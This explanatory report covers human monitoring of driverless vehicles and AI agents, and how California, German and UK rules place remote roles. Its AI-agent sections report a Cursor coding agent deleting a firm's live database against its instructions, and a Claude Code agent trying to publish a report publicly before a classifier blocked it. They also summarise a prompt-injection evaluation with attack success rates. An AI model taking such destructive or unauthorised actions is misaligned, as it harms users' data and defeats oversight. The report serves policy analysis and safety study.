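# Human monitoring and remote operators for autonomous vehicles and AI agents: rules, practice and evidence

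## Who watches an autonomous system, and the words for it

Autonomous vehicles and AI agents carry out tasks without a person directing each step, but people still help run them. Some sit in the vehicle. Others answer questions from a distant control centre, approve a program's commands one by one, or read the logs after something has gone wrong. All of this is called human monitoring. Laws on autonomous vehicles specify in some detail who must do it, while the duties that apply to AI agents are weaker. Both sets of rules rely on a small set of terms, most of which come from road vehicles, and people use several of them for quite different jobs.

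### A taxi and a coding agent in difficulty

On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty driverless taxi run by Waymo came towards a school bus in Austin, Texas. The bus was picking up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and Texas law requires drivers to wait. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described what followed in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The taxi stopped and sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The taxi then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed it, and there was no crash.

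The person in Novi could answer the taxi's question but could not brake the taxi, and nobody had to watch what it did after receiving the answer. Waymo wrote in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote staff do not continuously monitor any vehicle or group of vehicles. They respond when a car sends a request.

The software agent was Claude Code, a program in which an AI model writes software and runs commands on a user's machine. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a session inside Anthropic, the AI company that makes the program. The agent tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. A classifier, which checks each action before it runs, blocked that step, and the user got a prompt asking what to do instead. This user was better placed than the person in Novi, because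 the action had not happened yet and a delay would not hold up traffic.

Sometimes an AI agent acts without asking anyone first. In April 2026, a coding agent from the company Cursor hit a credential mismatch during a routine task for PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car-rental businesses. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that held the firm's live database and its backups. The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. No one at the firm was in a position to refuse the deletion, which took about nine seconds according to the founder's account, reported by Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The firm later got its data back.

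### The driving task, its levels and its limits

Most of the vocabulary comes from *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineers' association SAE International. The central term is the dynamic driving task, which consists of steering, controlling speed, noticing and responding to what is on the road, and planning and signalling manoeuvres. The task excludes deciding whether to travel and where to go. An automated driving system is hardware and software that can perform this whole task for a sustained period.

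SAE sorts vehicles by how much of the driving the system does. At Level 2 (partial automation), the system steers and controls speed, while the driver watches the road and responds to whatever the system misses. At Level 3 (conditional automation), the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when the system alerts them. At Level 4 (high automation), the system does all the driving within set conditions and handles its own failures without needing a person to take over. At Level 5 (full automation), it does the same wherever and whenever a human driver could drive.

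In its summary *Automated Driving* (2014), SAE called these levels "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal". Calling a car Level 4 therefore describes its design, but doesn't establish whether the design works or what duties the company owes.

The "set conditions" of Level 4 are called the operational design domain, which covers the places, roads, speeds, weather and times in which a system is meant to work. Fallback is the response when something fails or the vehicle leaves that domain. Either a person or a system continues driving, or the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state. At Level 3 the person performs the fallback and must also react to some failures without any request from the system, as the list of duties in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* shows. At Level 4 the vehicle performs it. *Aurora's Responses to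 Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the example of a driverless truck that requests help and gets no reply, which should then carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

Stopping does not always make a system safe. After another Waymo taxi hit a student in Santa Monica, it stopped in the travel lane. The NTSB reported that a remote staff member called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb. For software, the broader term is safe state, a condition in which someone can leave the system alone without further harm. A parked car would likely qualify, but a database with a half-finished change may not.

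### Five roles

Five jobs recur in vehicle rules and in the running of AI agents.

| Role | Where the person is | What the person can do | When the person must attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test driver | In the driver's seat of a test vehicle | Take over steering and brakes at once | Throughout the drive |
| Remote driver | Outside the driver's seat, usually in a control centre | Steer, brake and accelerate in real time | As long as the remote driving lasts |
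| Remote assistant | At a distance | Give information, advice or a new goal while the vehicle drives itself | On a request, or on noticing a problem |
| Approver of single actions | At a screen | Allow or refuse one action before it happens | Whenever the system pauses for approval |
| On-call responder | Anywhere with a connection | Answer, stop the system or send help | After an alert or a request |

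People who monitor an autonomous vehicle from inside it are not necessarily test drivers, and job titles alone do not show who can brake. When Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin in 2025, it put "safety monitors" in the passenger seats. Aurora moved an observer into the driver's seat of its trucks at a manufacturer's request, but insisted that this person would not operate the vehicle. The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can’t quit humans* describes these jobs alongside those of remote operators at the Chinese company Baidu, who could take control of a car when necessary.

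One company may also combine roles. Tesla's remote staff normally give advice or change a car's path. In its reply to Senator Edward Markey, Tesla explained that they may drive the car as a last resort. They can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits its speed to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. In February 2026, Waymo said that nobody had used it outside training.

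A Waymo staff member is usually both an "on-call responder", which describes when the person pays attention, and a "remote assistant", which describes what the person contributes. Driverless vehicles can also have approvers, as at May Mobility, another driverless-vehicle company, where remote staff approve driving choices the vehicle proposes that go beyond its pre-approved behaviour.

Engineers sometimes use other terms for these roles. A human is *in the loop* when an action waits for that person's approval, and *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. Claude Code used to keep a human in the loop by default, requiring the user's approval for every file change and shell command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) called this arrangement a bottleneck once sessions last for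 hours or several run in parallel. Since August 2026, a classifier has made most of these decisions by default on several of the product's plans. The classifier is an automated monitor, which is software that checks a system's behaviour and raises an alert or stops it. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action. The user can therefore change from an on-call responder to an approver during a session without having chosen either role.

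### What "monitoring" can mean

Vehicle companies' replies to Senator Markey in early 2026 show that "monitor" can mean several things. Zoox says its remote staff monitor the whole fleet but join in only when a car requests help. Tesla's staff monitor a queue of help requests and cannot connect to a car at will. Aurora monitors its remote sessions by recording them and studying the recordings. Waymo objected to comparisons between its staff and aircraft dispatchers, saying that dispatchers follow a flight from beginning to end.

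"Monitoring" may mean continuous watching, answering requests, or reviewing records afterwards, and a rule written for one of these may do nothing for the others. A law requiring companies to answer any request for help within ten seconds would not have saved the PocketOS database, because the agent made no request. It would not have helped the pedestrian whom a Cruise robotaxi dragged along a San Francisco street, either. Koopman recounts in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that the car sent an alert to its control centre but began to pull over without waiting for a reply. The law also would not have helped in Austin, where the car did get an answer.

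A duty to watch continuously would cover cases in which the machine does not request help. Waymo could not meet that duty as it now operates, with about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 vehicles. Reviewing records is slower. Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 after reports of earlier school-bus incidents, and the taxi in Austin passed the school bus a month later.

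Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, do not treat remote monitoring as a separate role. They argue that a person can monitor well only with an objective that defines what to detect and what to react to. In their scheme, a remote driver has to watch throughout. A remote assistant can stop watching while the vehicle stays within its design domain, but has to keep watching if the assistant's advice takes the vehicle outside that domain, where the vehicle's collision avoidance may no longer be reliable.

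### AI agents, and tests with the safeguards off

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a browser, a terminal or an online account. An agent test is a training run or an evaluation in which a developer lets an agent act in order to improve or measure it. During a test, the agent may take actions that have real effects on real computers.

Developers often run these tests with some safeguards switched off or left out. A test of the protected product cannot show whether the model behaved well or a safeguard caught it misbehaving. In an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, the testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, in which instructions planted in outside content were meant to make coding agents act against their users, for instance by leaking data or committing fraud. All the agents had the same plain browser connection,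 without the protections that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their own browser extensions, so Anthropic called the results "a measurement of the underlying model". Comparing runs with and without a safeguard also gives an idea of how much it helps. The attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access to the machine, and 5.83% of the time when an automated reviewer checked its actions.

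When an agent's safeguards are off, the test environment has to provide the protection instead. Anthropic warned users not to skip permission checks outside isolated environments. The comparison with cars is limited here, because a test vehicle commonly carries a driver who can take over from unproven software, whereas an agent test has nobody in that role unless the developer assigns someone.

### Is a remote assistant a driver?

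Vehicle companies insist on the word "assistance". Waymo says it uses no remote drivers and that its cars can accept or reject input from remote staff. Aurora says it led an industry consortium's work on definitions to separate remote assistance from remote driving. The newsletter Changing Lanes agrees with Waymo and likens the job to air traffic control, but notes that the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide do operate cars remotely.

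Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who has worked on self-driving car safety for decades, thinks the distinction lets companies avoid accountability. In January 2024, a remote assistant gave a Waymo taxi in San Francisco a wrong instruction at a red light. The taxi entered the junction, and a moped rider who had the green light fell, apparently while reacting to it. *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2025) notes that whoever decides to enter a junction against a red light would normally count as the driver, and suggests that the assistant was therefore driving. Koopman's test is whether the remote person's decision can harm other road users, regardless of whether that person has a steering wheel.

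Waymo told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that remote advice is only one additional input to the car. Koopman replied in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the same is true of an accelerator pedal, since in modern cars a computer weighs the pedal along with many other inputs. He also suggested that a Waymo taxi might drop to Level 2 for the few tens of seconds while it waits for help. This fits less well than the pedal comparison, because a Level 2 driver watches the road the whole time and can brake, and Waymo's assistants do neither.

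Shi and colleagues distinguish remote assistance from remote driving by how the vehicle uses the person's input. They divide the work of the vehicle's software into three stages: *sense* (what is around the vehicle), *plan* (what to do about it) and *act* (moving the steering, throttle and brakes). If the vehicle uses the input only in sensing or planning, the person is assisting. If the input goes to the controllers or actuators, the person is driving. The distinction does not depend on the equipment the person uses. For example, an assistant could turn a steering wheel to indicate that a dark patch on the road is a shadow the car can drive over, and the car would use this as information about the patch.

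By that criterion, the answers in Austin and San Francisco were assistance, and a Tesla employee moving a car at 10 mph is driving it. Waymo's 2 mph tool is harder to classify, because that depends on whether the car's planner can still revise the movement. An outsider cannot tell this from the control room, but an auditor might be able to. In 2025 Waymo had the certification firm TÜV SÜD check, among other things, whether its staff's work met the definition of remote assistance.

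The criterion identifies who carries out the driving task, whereas Koopman is asking who can cause a crash, and a remote assistant clearly can. All seven companies in Senator Edward J. Markey's inquiry gave assurances that the car will reject dangerous advice. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites the Austin school bus as a reason to doubt this. The doubt seems especially well founded when the advice answers a question the car sent because its sensor data were inconclusive. The car can check a suggested path against the obstacles its sensors detect, but it is much less able to check that kind of answer.

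"Remote driver" is still worth keeping as a term for people who control a vehicle in real time, since they need a fast connection and constant attention in a way that assistants do not. But calling only these people drivers doesn't mean that an assistant's mistakes are harmless. Koopman would not blame the assistants for those mistakes, and would make the system's manufacturer primarily responsible for any mishap in which a remote person was not fully controlling the vehicle through a wheel and pedals.

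## California's rules for testing and running driverless vehicles

On April 28, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted regulations that set different licence, check and training requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* lists three rounds of public comment on the drafts, the first of which opened in April 2025. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the changes the most significant since the DMV first permitted driverless testing and deployment in April 2018.

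A manufacturer needs one permit to test with a driver in the seat, then another to test with the seat empty, and then a third to deploy. Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 miles for heavy ones, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Heavy vehicles are those with a gross weight rating of 10,001 pounds or more, which California previously excluded from the programme. "Manufacturer" includes a company that installs its own driving system in another company's cars.

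### Testing with a driver in the seat

The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers any vehicle that a company is designing to reach SAE Level 3, 4 or 5, even if the prototype still needs someone to watch it. A company therefore can't avoid needing a testing permit by putting a person in the seat and calling the car a driver-assistance product.

Before using public roads, a manufacturer must test under controlled conditions that resemble each operational design domain as closely as practicable. It must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages. Finally, it must submit a description of its safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. During testing, it may carry members of the public only if it doesn't charge them.

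The test driver must have held a licence for the past three years, have no more than one violation point, and not have been at fault in a crash that injured or killed someone. A conviction or licence suspension for drink- or drug-driving in the past ten years disqualifies a person. The DMV issues each test driver a personal permit, and the manufacturer must immediately remove anyone who stops meeting the conditions.

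The manufacturer must also run a training course. An experienced driver gives behind-the-wheel instruction on the system's capabilities and limits, and trainees practise recovering from hazardous situations. The instruction must suit both the trainee's experience with the technology and the technology's maturity, so a newcomer should get different preparation for an early prototype than for a nearly finished product.

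Section 227.32(a) requires the test driver either to have situational awareness of the system and the vehicle in relation to the driving environment, or to be actively monitoring the vehicle's operations and capable of taking over immediately. Read alone, this would allow a driver who knows roughly what is going on but isn't actively monitoring the car. It is also unclear whether the driver must be able to take over under both options or only the second.

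The definition of a test driver closes much of this gap. It describes someone "expected to monitor the driving environment", who supervises the vehicle and can take control at any time. Another section bars testing unless the person in the seat has the task of supervising, so the "or" probably doesn't excuse a company that tells its drivers to relax. It could matter more after a crash, when a driver who had looked away might still claim to have been aware of the situation. Article 3.7 does not define situational awareness or require a camera or other device to show where the driver was looking.

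California's rules do not limit how long a person may supervise a light vehicle. Test drivers of heavy trucks must follow the same hours-of-service rules as ordinary truck drivers. For everyone else, employers set the length of a shift, within general labour law.

### What the miles do and do not test

Before applying for a driverless testing permit, the manufacturer of a light vehicle must drive 50,000 miles in autonomous mode with test drivers, throughout the operational design domain it wants to use. The requirement is 10,000 miles for vehicles that can't exceed 25 mph and 500,000 miles for trucks. Truck makers may drive up to 400,000 of those miles in other states if they supply the reports California would have required, but they must drive the remaining 100,000 in the intended operating area in California.

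A company must go back to test drivers if it later wants to add a new area, type of road or operating hours, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 mph. It must then complete another 25,000 test miles for a light vehicle or 250,000 for a heavy one. The rule is sensible because a system's record on city streets in daylight is weak evidence of how it will perform on a freeway at night.

The thresholds are low for finding rare failures. If a failure happens at random, on average once in 100,000 miles, there is about a 60% chance that it won't happen during a 50,000-mile test. It would almost certainly happen at least once in 500,000 miles. The test mileage can expose frequent problems in a light vehicle, but the DMV has to rely on the safety case for rare ones.

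The miles driven in the first phase are also poor evidence of how well remote staff perform, because the test driver in the seat can handle whatever the car can't. The manufacturer also doesn't yet have to describe its remote operations in the safety case. A company could finish this phase without a remote assistant answering any requests, so the first trips that depend on remote staff may be those with nobody in the driver's seat.

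### Remote drivers and remote assistants

Article 3.7 distinguishes the two remote roles by whether the person drives the vehicle in real time, so telling a vehicle that it needs to stop counts as assistance. It sets different requirements for each role.

| Requirement in testing | Test driver | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Right class, held for three years | Right endorsements, held for three years | Any valid driver's licence |
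| Check of driving record | Yes | Yes | No |
| Personal permit from the DMV | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training | Course on the system and on defensive driving | Certification for each remote driving task | Certification for each type of request |
| Fatigue | Hours limits for heavy vehicles | Company must describe its fatigue risks; hours limits for heavy vehicles | No requirement |
| Attention | Supervises throughout | Watches the road as part of driving | No stated duty to watch |

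The requirements for assistants are light given the harm assistants can cause, as the moped rider's fall in San Francisco showed. Under the 2026 rules, a person with a poor driving record could still do the job. The DMV seems to have assumed that advising a car takes less driving skill than driving it, which is reasonable. But fatigue is as likely to affect assistants, who judge camera images, as remote drivers, and the rules require only the remote drivers' employers to say how they will reduce it.

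The training rule more directly addresses the mistakes that assistants make. A company may assign a request only to someone it has trained and certified for that kind of request, and it must keep a current list of who holds which certification. For example, a request to check whether a vehicle is a school bus with active signals should go to someone who has passed an assessment on such requests. However, the company designs the assessment, and the DMV sets no pass mark.

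In California testing, both remote drivers and remote assistants must be able to immobilise the vehicle and bring it to "a controlled stop in its current travel path". The vehicle must then stay stopped and do nothing more in autonomous mode. By contrast, the worker in Novi who answered the taxi in Austin could not brake it. Under the definition that Shi and colleagues proposed, being able to stop the vehicle does not make the assistant a driver, as long as the assistant only orders the stop and the vehicle's own software carries it out. A stop in the current path may leave the car in a traffic lane, so the remote worker has to judge whether stopping there is better than letting it continue.

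### Who has to watch

Being able to stop a car helps only if someone notices that it should stop. California's earlier rules had one remote role, the remote operator, whose definition included monitoring the vehicle. The DMV replaced it with two roles, remote driver and remote assistant, and neither definition mentions monitoring. A remote driver must still watch the road while driving, because the DMV counts that as part of the driving task. A remote assistant has no duty to watch before a request arrives or after answering it.

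The manufacturer is now responsible for monitoring. For a driverless test, it must certify that it has a "system and process" to continuously monitor the vehicle's status and functionality, along with the two-way communication link. The system must use a redundant communications network, so that one network failure doesn't cut the vehicle off. The manufacturer must also explain how it will do the monitoring and which data it will use.

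This wording does not require a person to watch a screen. Software that checks each vehicle's sensors, position and connection every second could satisfy it, so the person's duty is now largely to respond when an alarm goes off rather than to watch.

This suits companies with large fleets, because software can check thousands of connections more reliably than people can. The software has to check "status and functionality", so it should catch a dead sensor or a dropped link. But it may well miss a car that is in good working order and is about to pass a stopped school bus, because the car's systems would not detect a problem.

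The regulations do not prescribe a single response to a failed link, so a company could design its vehicles to keep driving without a connection or to pull over at once. The manufacturer must describe any backup connections and what the driving system can do without them. It must also describe how staff will deal with a vehicle that has reached a minimal risk condition, including after a network failure, and who is responsible for what. Driverless testing is open only to Level 4 and 5 systems, which must handle their own fallback, and the manufacturer must explain how the vehicle would come to a controlled stop if that fallback failed.

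### What the safety case must cover

Most of what a company tells the DMV about its remote staff goes into the safety case. For several other topics in the safety case, such as the vehicle platform, the DMV lists what the description "may" include. For remote operations it lists what the description *shall* include:

- when the vehicle or the company calls on remote assistance, by what criteria, and how long a response takes;
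- which data the assistant receives, such as camera feeds and vehicle speed, and how these help the assistant understand the situation;
- the communication system, with the average and maximum latency between vehicle and assistant, and the tests showing that operations are robust despite the delay;
- how the company trains its remote drivers or assistants.

Latency is the time a signal takes to cross the link. Asking for the maximum as well as the average is useful because an average can hide dangerous cases, such as a link that usually takes a fifth of a second but may occasionally freeze for several seconds. Such a delay hardly matters for a parked car waiting for advice. But a car moving at 30 mph covers 44 feet every second, so a remote driver who sees the road one second late is steering by a view from 44 feet behind the car's current position.

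The wording mentions latency only between the vehicle and the remote assistant, although delay is much more dangerous in remote driving. The DMV could presumably still ask about latency in remote driving, since it may request any further information it needs to assess safety.

Network latency is only part of the delay. A request may also wait in a queue before a person looks at the images, understands them and replies. The safety case must cover these response times too, but Article 3.7 sets no upper limit on them or on latency. A company may choose its own figures but must argue that they are safe enough.

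That makes the quality of the DMV's review important. The department may bring in outside experts. It must approve a testing application if it is "sufficient and all requirements have been met", and the law-firm publication Inside Global Tech points out that the DMV decides what is sufficient. The DMV can therefore reject a weak argument about remote staffing, but a company can't know in advance what latency would be too long, and outsiders will find it hard to check whether the DMV treated two companies alike. Companies may also ask the DMV to keep confidential business information out of the public version.

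### Thirty seconds for officials, two minutes for the fleet

The regulations set some fixed time limits for responding to police officers, firefighters and other emergency officials. Since July 1, 2026, a company applying for or renewing a driverless testing permit for light vehicles must certify that it runs a dedicated emergency telephone line whenever its vehicles are on public roads. Staff must answer within 30 seconds. Each vehicle must also have a two-way voice device that lets an official beside it reach a person within 30 seconds. Heavy trucks need an emergency line with the same time limit.

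The person who answers must have "situational awareness of the autonomous vehicle", the same undefined term used in the test driver's duties. The DMV probably wants someone who can quickly bring up the vehicle's location and cameras, rather than a call-centre worker who takes a message. It can hardly expect this person to have been watching the car already. The company must also have remote staff who can immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs.

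The second limit applies to whole areas. An official dealing with a fire, for example, can send a company an electronic message marking out a zone that its vehicles must leave or avoid. The company must send that instruction to its fleet within two minutes of receiving the message. The limit covers only sending the instruction, so a car stuck behind a fire engine may receive it on time and still be unable to leave.

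The rules require that an official who calls about a stopped taxi reach a person within 30 seconds, but they set no comparable limit for answering a request for help from the car. If the car needs advice about a school bus, for example, the answer can take as long as the company's safety case allows. This makes some sense, because a car waiting for advice should be standing still, and hurrying the assistant could produce more wrong answers. But a car waiting in a junction is already in the way, and officials may only call once it has become a problem for them.

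### From testing to deployment

The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines deployment as running vehicles on public roads outside the DMV's testing programme. Before deployment, a light vehicle needs 50,000 miles of driverless testing in addition to 50,000 miles with a test driver. The DMV must also give public notice and find that the company has done enough testing to show that its system doesn't pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. Inside Global Tech notes that the regulations do not define "unreasonable risk".

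Companies must describe their remote operations, including latencies and response times, for deployment as well as for driverless testing. The definitions of the two remote roles also apply to both stages, so the rules still cover a company's remote drivers after testing ends. By the deployment stage, the company should have real figures from its driverless tests, which the DMV can compare with what it promised in its earlier application.

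If something goes wrong, the DMV can restrict a company's operations without withdrawing its permit. It can limit the size of the fleet, where and how fast the vehicles drive, or the weather they drive in. During testing, it can also order the company to put a test driver or support worker back in the vehicle under certain conditions. This is useful because it restores a person who can see the road and brake where the remote arrangement has proved inadequate, while letting the rest of the testing continue.

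### The robotaxi law of September 2026

The DMV's rules focus on reaching a person by phone or radio. While the legislature was considering a further bill, Damon Conklin of the League of California Cities, which represents city governments, complained in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026) that the rules did not require a company to send anyone to the scene. He argued that this could leave local emergency crews to deal with stranded vehicles by themselves.

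That bill, SB 1246, became law on September 30, 2026, and takes effect on July 1, 2028. It creates a new role, the local incident technician, according to the legislature's digest of the final version on CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). A company must dispatch one immediately when it learns of a crash or other incident, or when an emergency official or 911 centre asks. The DMV must adopt guidelines on reasonable arrival times by the day the law takes effect.

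Companies must also plan for many vehicles failing at once, as happened in San Francisco's power cut of December 2025. They will need enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that may run at the same time. If a fleetwide failure could endanger traffic or hold up emergency crews, the company must tell local authorities where its vehicles are and what state they are in. It must send technicians, where appropriate, to vehicles that remote staff cannot recover. For commercial vehicles without manual controls, remote staff must be able to shut the vehicle down, drive it where officials direct, or shift it into neutral so that officials can move it.

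Remote drivers will have to be in the United States and hold a licence valid for the vehicle in California. The final digest applies this rule only to remote drivers. The bill as it stood in May also covered remote assistants and technicians, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's analysis, *SB 1246* (2026). The change matters to Waymo, which has remote assistants abroad and says it has no remote drivers. If officials use the DMV's definition of "remote driver", those assistants can stay abroad. A Tesla employee who remotely moves a stranded car at low speed would probably have to be in the United States.

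Lawmakers also dropped a fixed staffing ratio and a fixed response time. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, testimony from a free-market think tank that opposed the bill, describes an early version that required at least one remote worker for every three vehicles and technicians on the scene within ten minutes. For a fleet the size of Waymo's, the ratio would have meant about 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. The think tank objected that the ratio ignored how often vehicles request help and how different the two remote jobs are, and that the ten-minute limit ignored distance and traffic. The final law leaves the arrival time to the DMV, and its digest contains no staffing ratio.

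Cities and counties will be able to sue companies that break certain parts of the law, although a violation is not a crime. The maximum fine is $10,000, according to International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) reports that the penalty for obstruction applies when a vehicle blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. A company that answered a fire captain's call within 30 seconds but left its car in front of the fire engine for another 25 minutes would therefore not face that fine.

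## How other vehicle laws place the duty to supervise and take over

California makes the company responsible for monitoring its vehicles and lets it decide how much of the monitoring a person does. Other jurisdictions divide the work differently. Their laws vary on whether a person must watch the vehicle, whether that person may or must drive it, what the vehicle must manage without help, and who can be fined, prosecuted or sued for damages when something goes wrong.

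### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany and France were the first countries in Europe to pass laws for Level 4 vehicles, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service. The German rules date from 2021 and are part of the Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), which parliament last amended in May 2026. An operator needs a permit for the vehicle, approval for the area where it will drive, and ordinary registration. The operator also needs a *Technische Aufsicht* (technical supervision), which the Act defines as a natural person who can switch off the vehicle's autonomous function and approve manoeuvres.

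This technical supervisor doesn't have to watch the road. The vehicle must be able to do all the driving within its approved area without anyone intervening or the supervisor constantly monitoring the trip. Most of the supervisor's duties begin when the vehicle sends a signal.

If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the only way past is across a solid line, the vehicle cannot continue without breaking traffic law. It must then bring itself to a minimal risk condition, which the Act defines as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. The vehicle proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor data about the situation. The supervisor must approve the manoeuvre if the data are good enough to judge it and the manoeuvre wouldn't endanger traffic. The vehicle then carries it out by itself.

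If the vehicle cannot handle some other problem, the supervisor may specify a manoeuvre instead of choosing from the vehicle's proposals. The vehicle must check the instruction, and if following it would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse and go to a minimal risk condition.

The taxi in Austin sent its remote staff a question about an object, whereas a German supervisor decides whether to approve a manoeuvre. People may check a bus's stop arms more carefully when they have to approve driving past it than when they only have to classify it, although the Act contains no evidence for that. A supervisor who misread the image could still approve the manoeuvre.

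The supervisor and the passengers must be able to switch off the autonomous function at any time, after which the vehicle stops safely by itself. However, the supervisor is required to do so only once the vehicle signals the need. If the software wrongly treats a situation as normal, the Act does not oblige the supervisor to notice, and California's rules leave a similar gap.

The German Act is stricter than California's rules about lost connections. If the radio link breaks, or if someone gains unauthorised access to it, the vehicle must go to a minimal risk condition. A California company can choose another response and justify it in its safety case. The German rule is easier to check, but it could leave a whole fleet stopped in the road when a mobile network fails.

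The Act sets few response times in seconds. The vehicle must call for the supervisor with "sufficient" time to spare, and after a safety stop the supervisor must contact the passengers without delay.

### Who pays and who is on record

Under the German Act, the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner or the company that runs it, must maintain the vehicle and make sure the supervisor's tasks get done. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle and its radio link are secure, and must offer training on the supervisor's tasks.

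For accident victims, the keeper is the most important liable party. German law makes the keeper of any motor vehicle liable for damage even without fault, and the 2021 rules kept this principle for autonomous vehicles. An injured cyclist therefore doesn't have to show that a remote supervisor made a mistake. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages consider this one of the most modern liability regimes for automated driving, but they say it is still unresolved how insurers and manufacturers will divide the cost. They also list the technical supervisor as a new party who can be liable.

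The keeper must record when the supervisor approved a manoeuvre, the commands sent to the vehicle, and connection details such as latency. The Federal Motor Transport Authority may collect these data, along with the supervisor's name and proof of qualifications, when it needs them to oversee safe operation. An investigator could then establish who approved a manoeuvre and how good the connection was at the time.

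### Germany's stricter rule for tests

The Act's section on testing requires a technical supervisor to be on site and continuously monitor any vehicle used to develop autonomous functions. In regular operation, by contrast, a technical supervisor is on call to respond when needed. "On site" does not necessarily mean in the driver's seat, so the wording might allow a supervisor to follow a slow delivery robot on foot.

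The rules sensibly require a developer to show that the vehicle can reach a safe state on its own before the developer may stop watching it. Older testing rules remain in force until six months after the transport ministry's detailed regulations on test permits take effect, so the change may come gradually.

Level 4 vehicles are still mostly in trials. Many German cities have public-transport projects, and some manufacturers planned to launch robotaxis during 2026. According to the studies and companies that the parliamentary researchers reviewed, wider use is held back mostly by the lack of internationally harmonised rules and standards, which makes it hard to sell the same vehicle outside Germany.

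### When the remote person is the driver

In Germany, a technical supervisor may not steer the vehicle. A separate ordinance, *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), covers remote driving. It took effect on December 1, 2025, and expires on November 30, 2030.

In the explanation it filed with the European Commission, the government presents remote driving as an interim solution until autonomous vehicles are ready for regular service. A remote driver could, for instance, take over when an autonomous vehicle reaches the edge of its operating area. The ordinance doesn't require the vehicle to have an automated driving system, so a person could also drive an ordinary car remotely for the whole trip.

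The remote driver is legally the driver while they control the vehicle or ought to be controlling it, so someone who walks away from the desk is still responsible. The remote driver must be at least 21, have held the right licence for three years, and work for the vehicle's keeper under an employment contract. Both the driver and the control equipment must be in Germany. A remote driver may drive only one vehicle at a time, and the vehicle may not exceed 80 km/h.

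California requires companies to report their latencies but sets no limit. The German ordinance limits latency to 0.2 seconds, which includes the time for the camera image to reach the screen and the time for a steering or braking command to reach the vehicle. At 50 km/h, the vehicle travels 2.78 metres in that time.

If latency rises above the limit, the control desk has to show a lower speed at which the vehicle would again travel no further during the delay:

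new speed = old speed × (0.2 seconds ÷ current latency)

At 50 km/h with a latency of 0.25 seconds, the new speed is 40 km/h. If the latency is still too high at 40 km/h, the desk repeats the calculation, which gives 32 km/h, and so on. The remote driver does the braking, because a sudden automatic slowdown could be dangerous in traffic.

The ordinance also provides for an alcohol breath test before the shift, and the desk must continuously check that the driver is present and attentive. If the driver leaves, the vehicle must go to a minimal risk condition. If the driver only seems inattentive, the desk first gives a warning, and the vehicle stops if the driver doesn't react. The vehicle must also stop by itself if an essential data link or driving system fails.

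This is far more specific than California's requirement that a test driver have "situational awareness". The attention check follows EU standards for driver-drowsiness and distraction warnings, so it can probably detect closed eyes or a turned head. Someone looking at the screen while thinking about something else will be harder to detect.

Keepers must regularly check their remote drivers' skills by accompanying drives, recording them or using a simulator. They must also pay for an independent scientific evaluation of how remote driving affects traffic and the drivers, with annual interim reports and a final report after 36 months. The evaluation will give lawmakers some evidence, including on whether the requirements were appropriate, when they decide whether to renew the ordinance.

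### The United Kingdom's licensed operator

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if one of its features can make it travel autonomously, safely and legally in particular places and circumstances. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and that no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car therefore fails the test if it is safe only because a person is monitoring it and ready to intervene, whether from the driver's seat or remotely.

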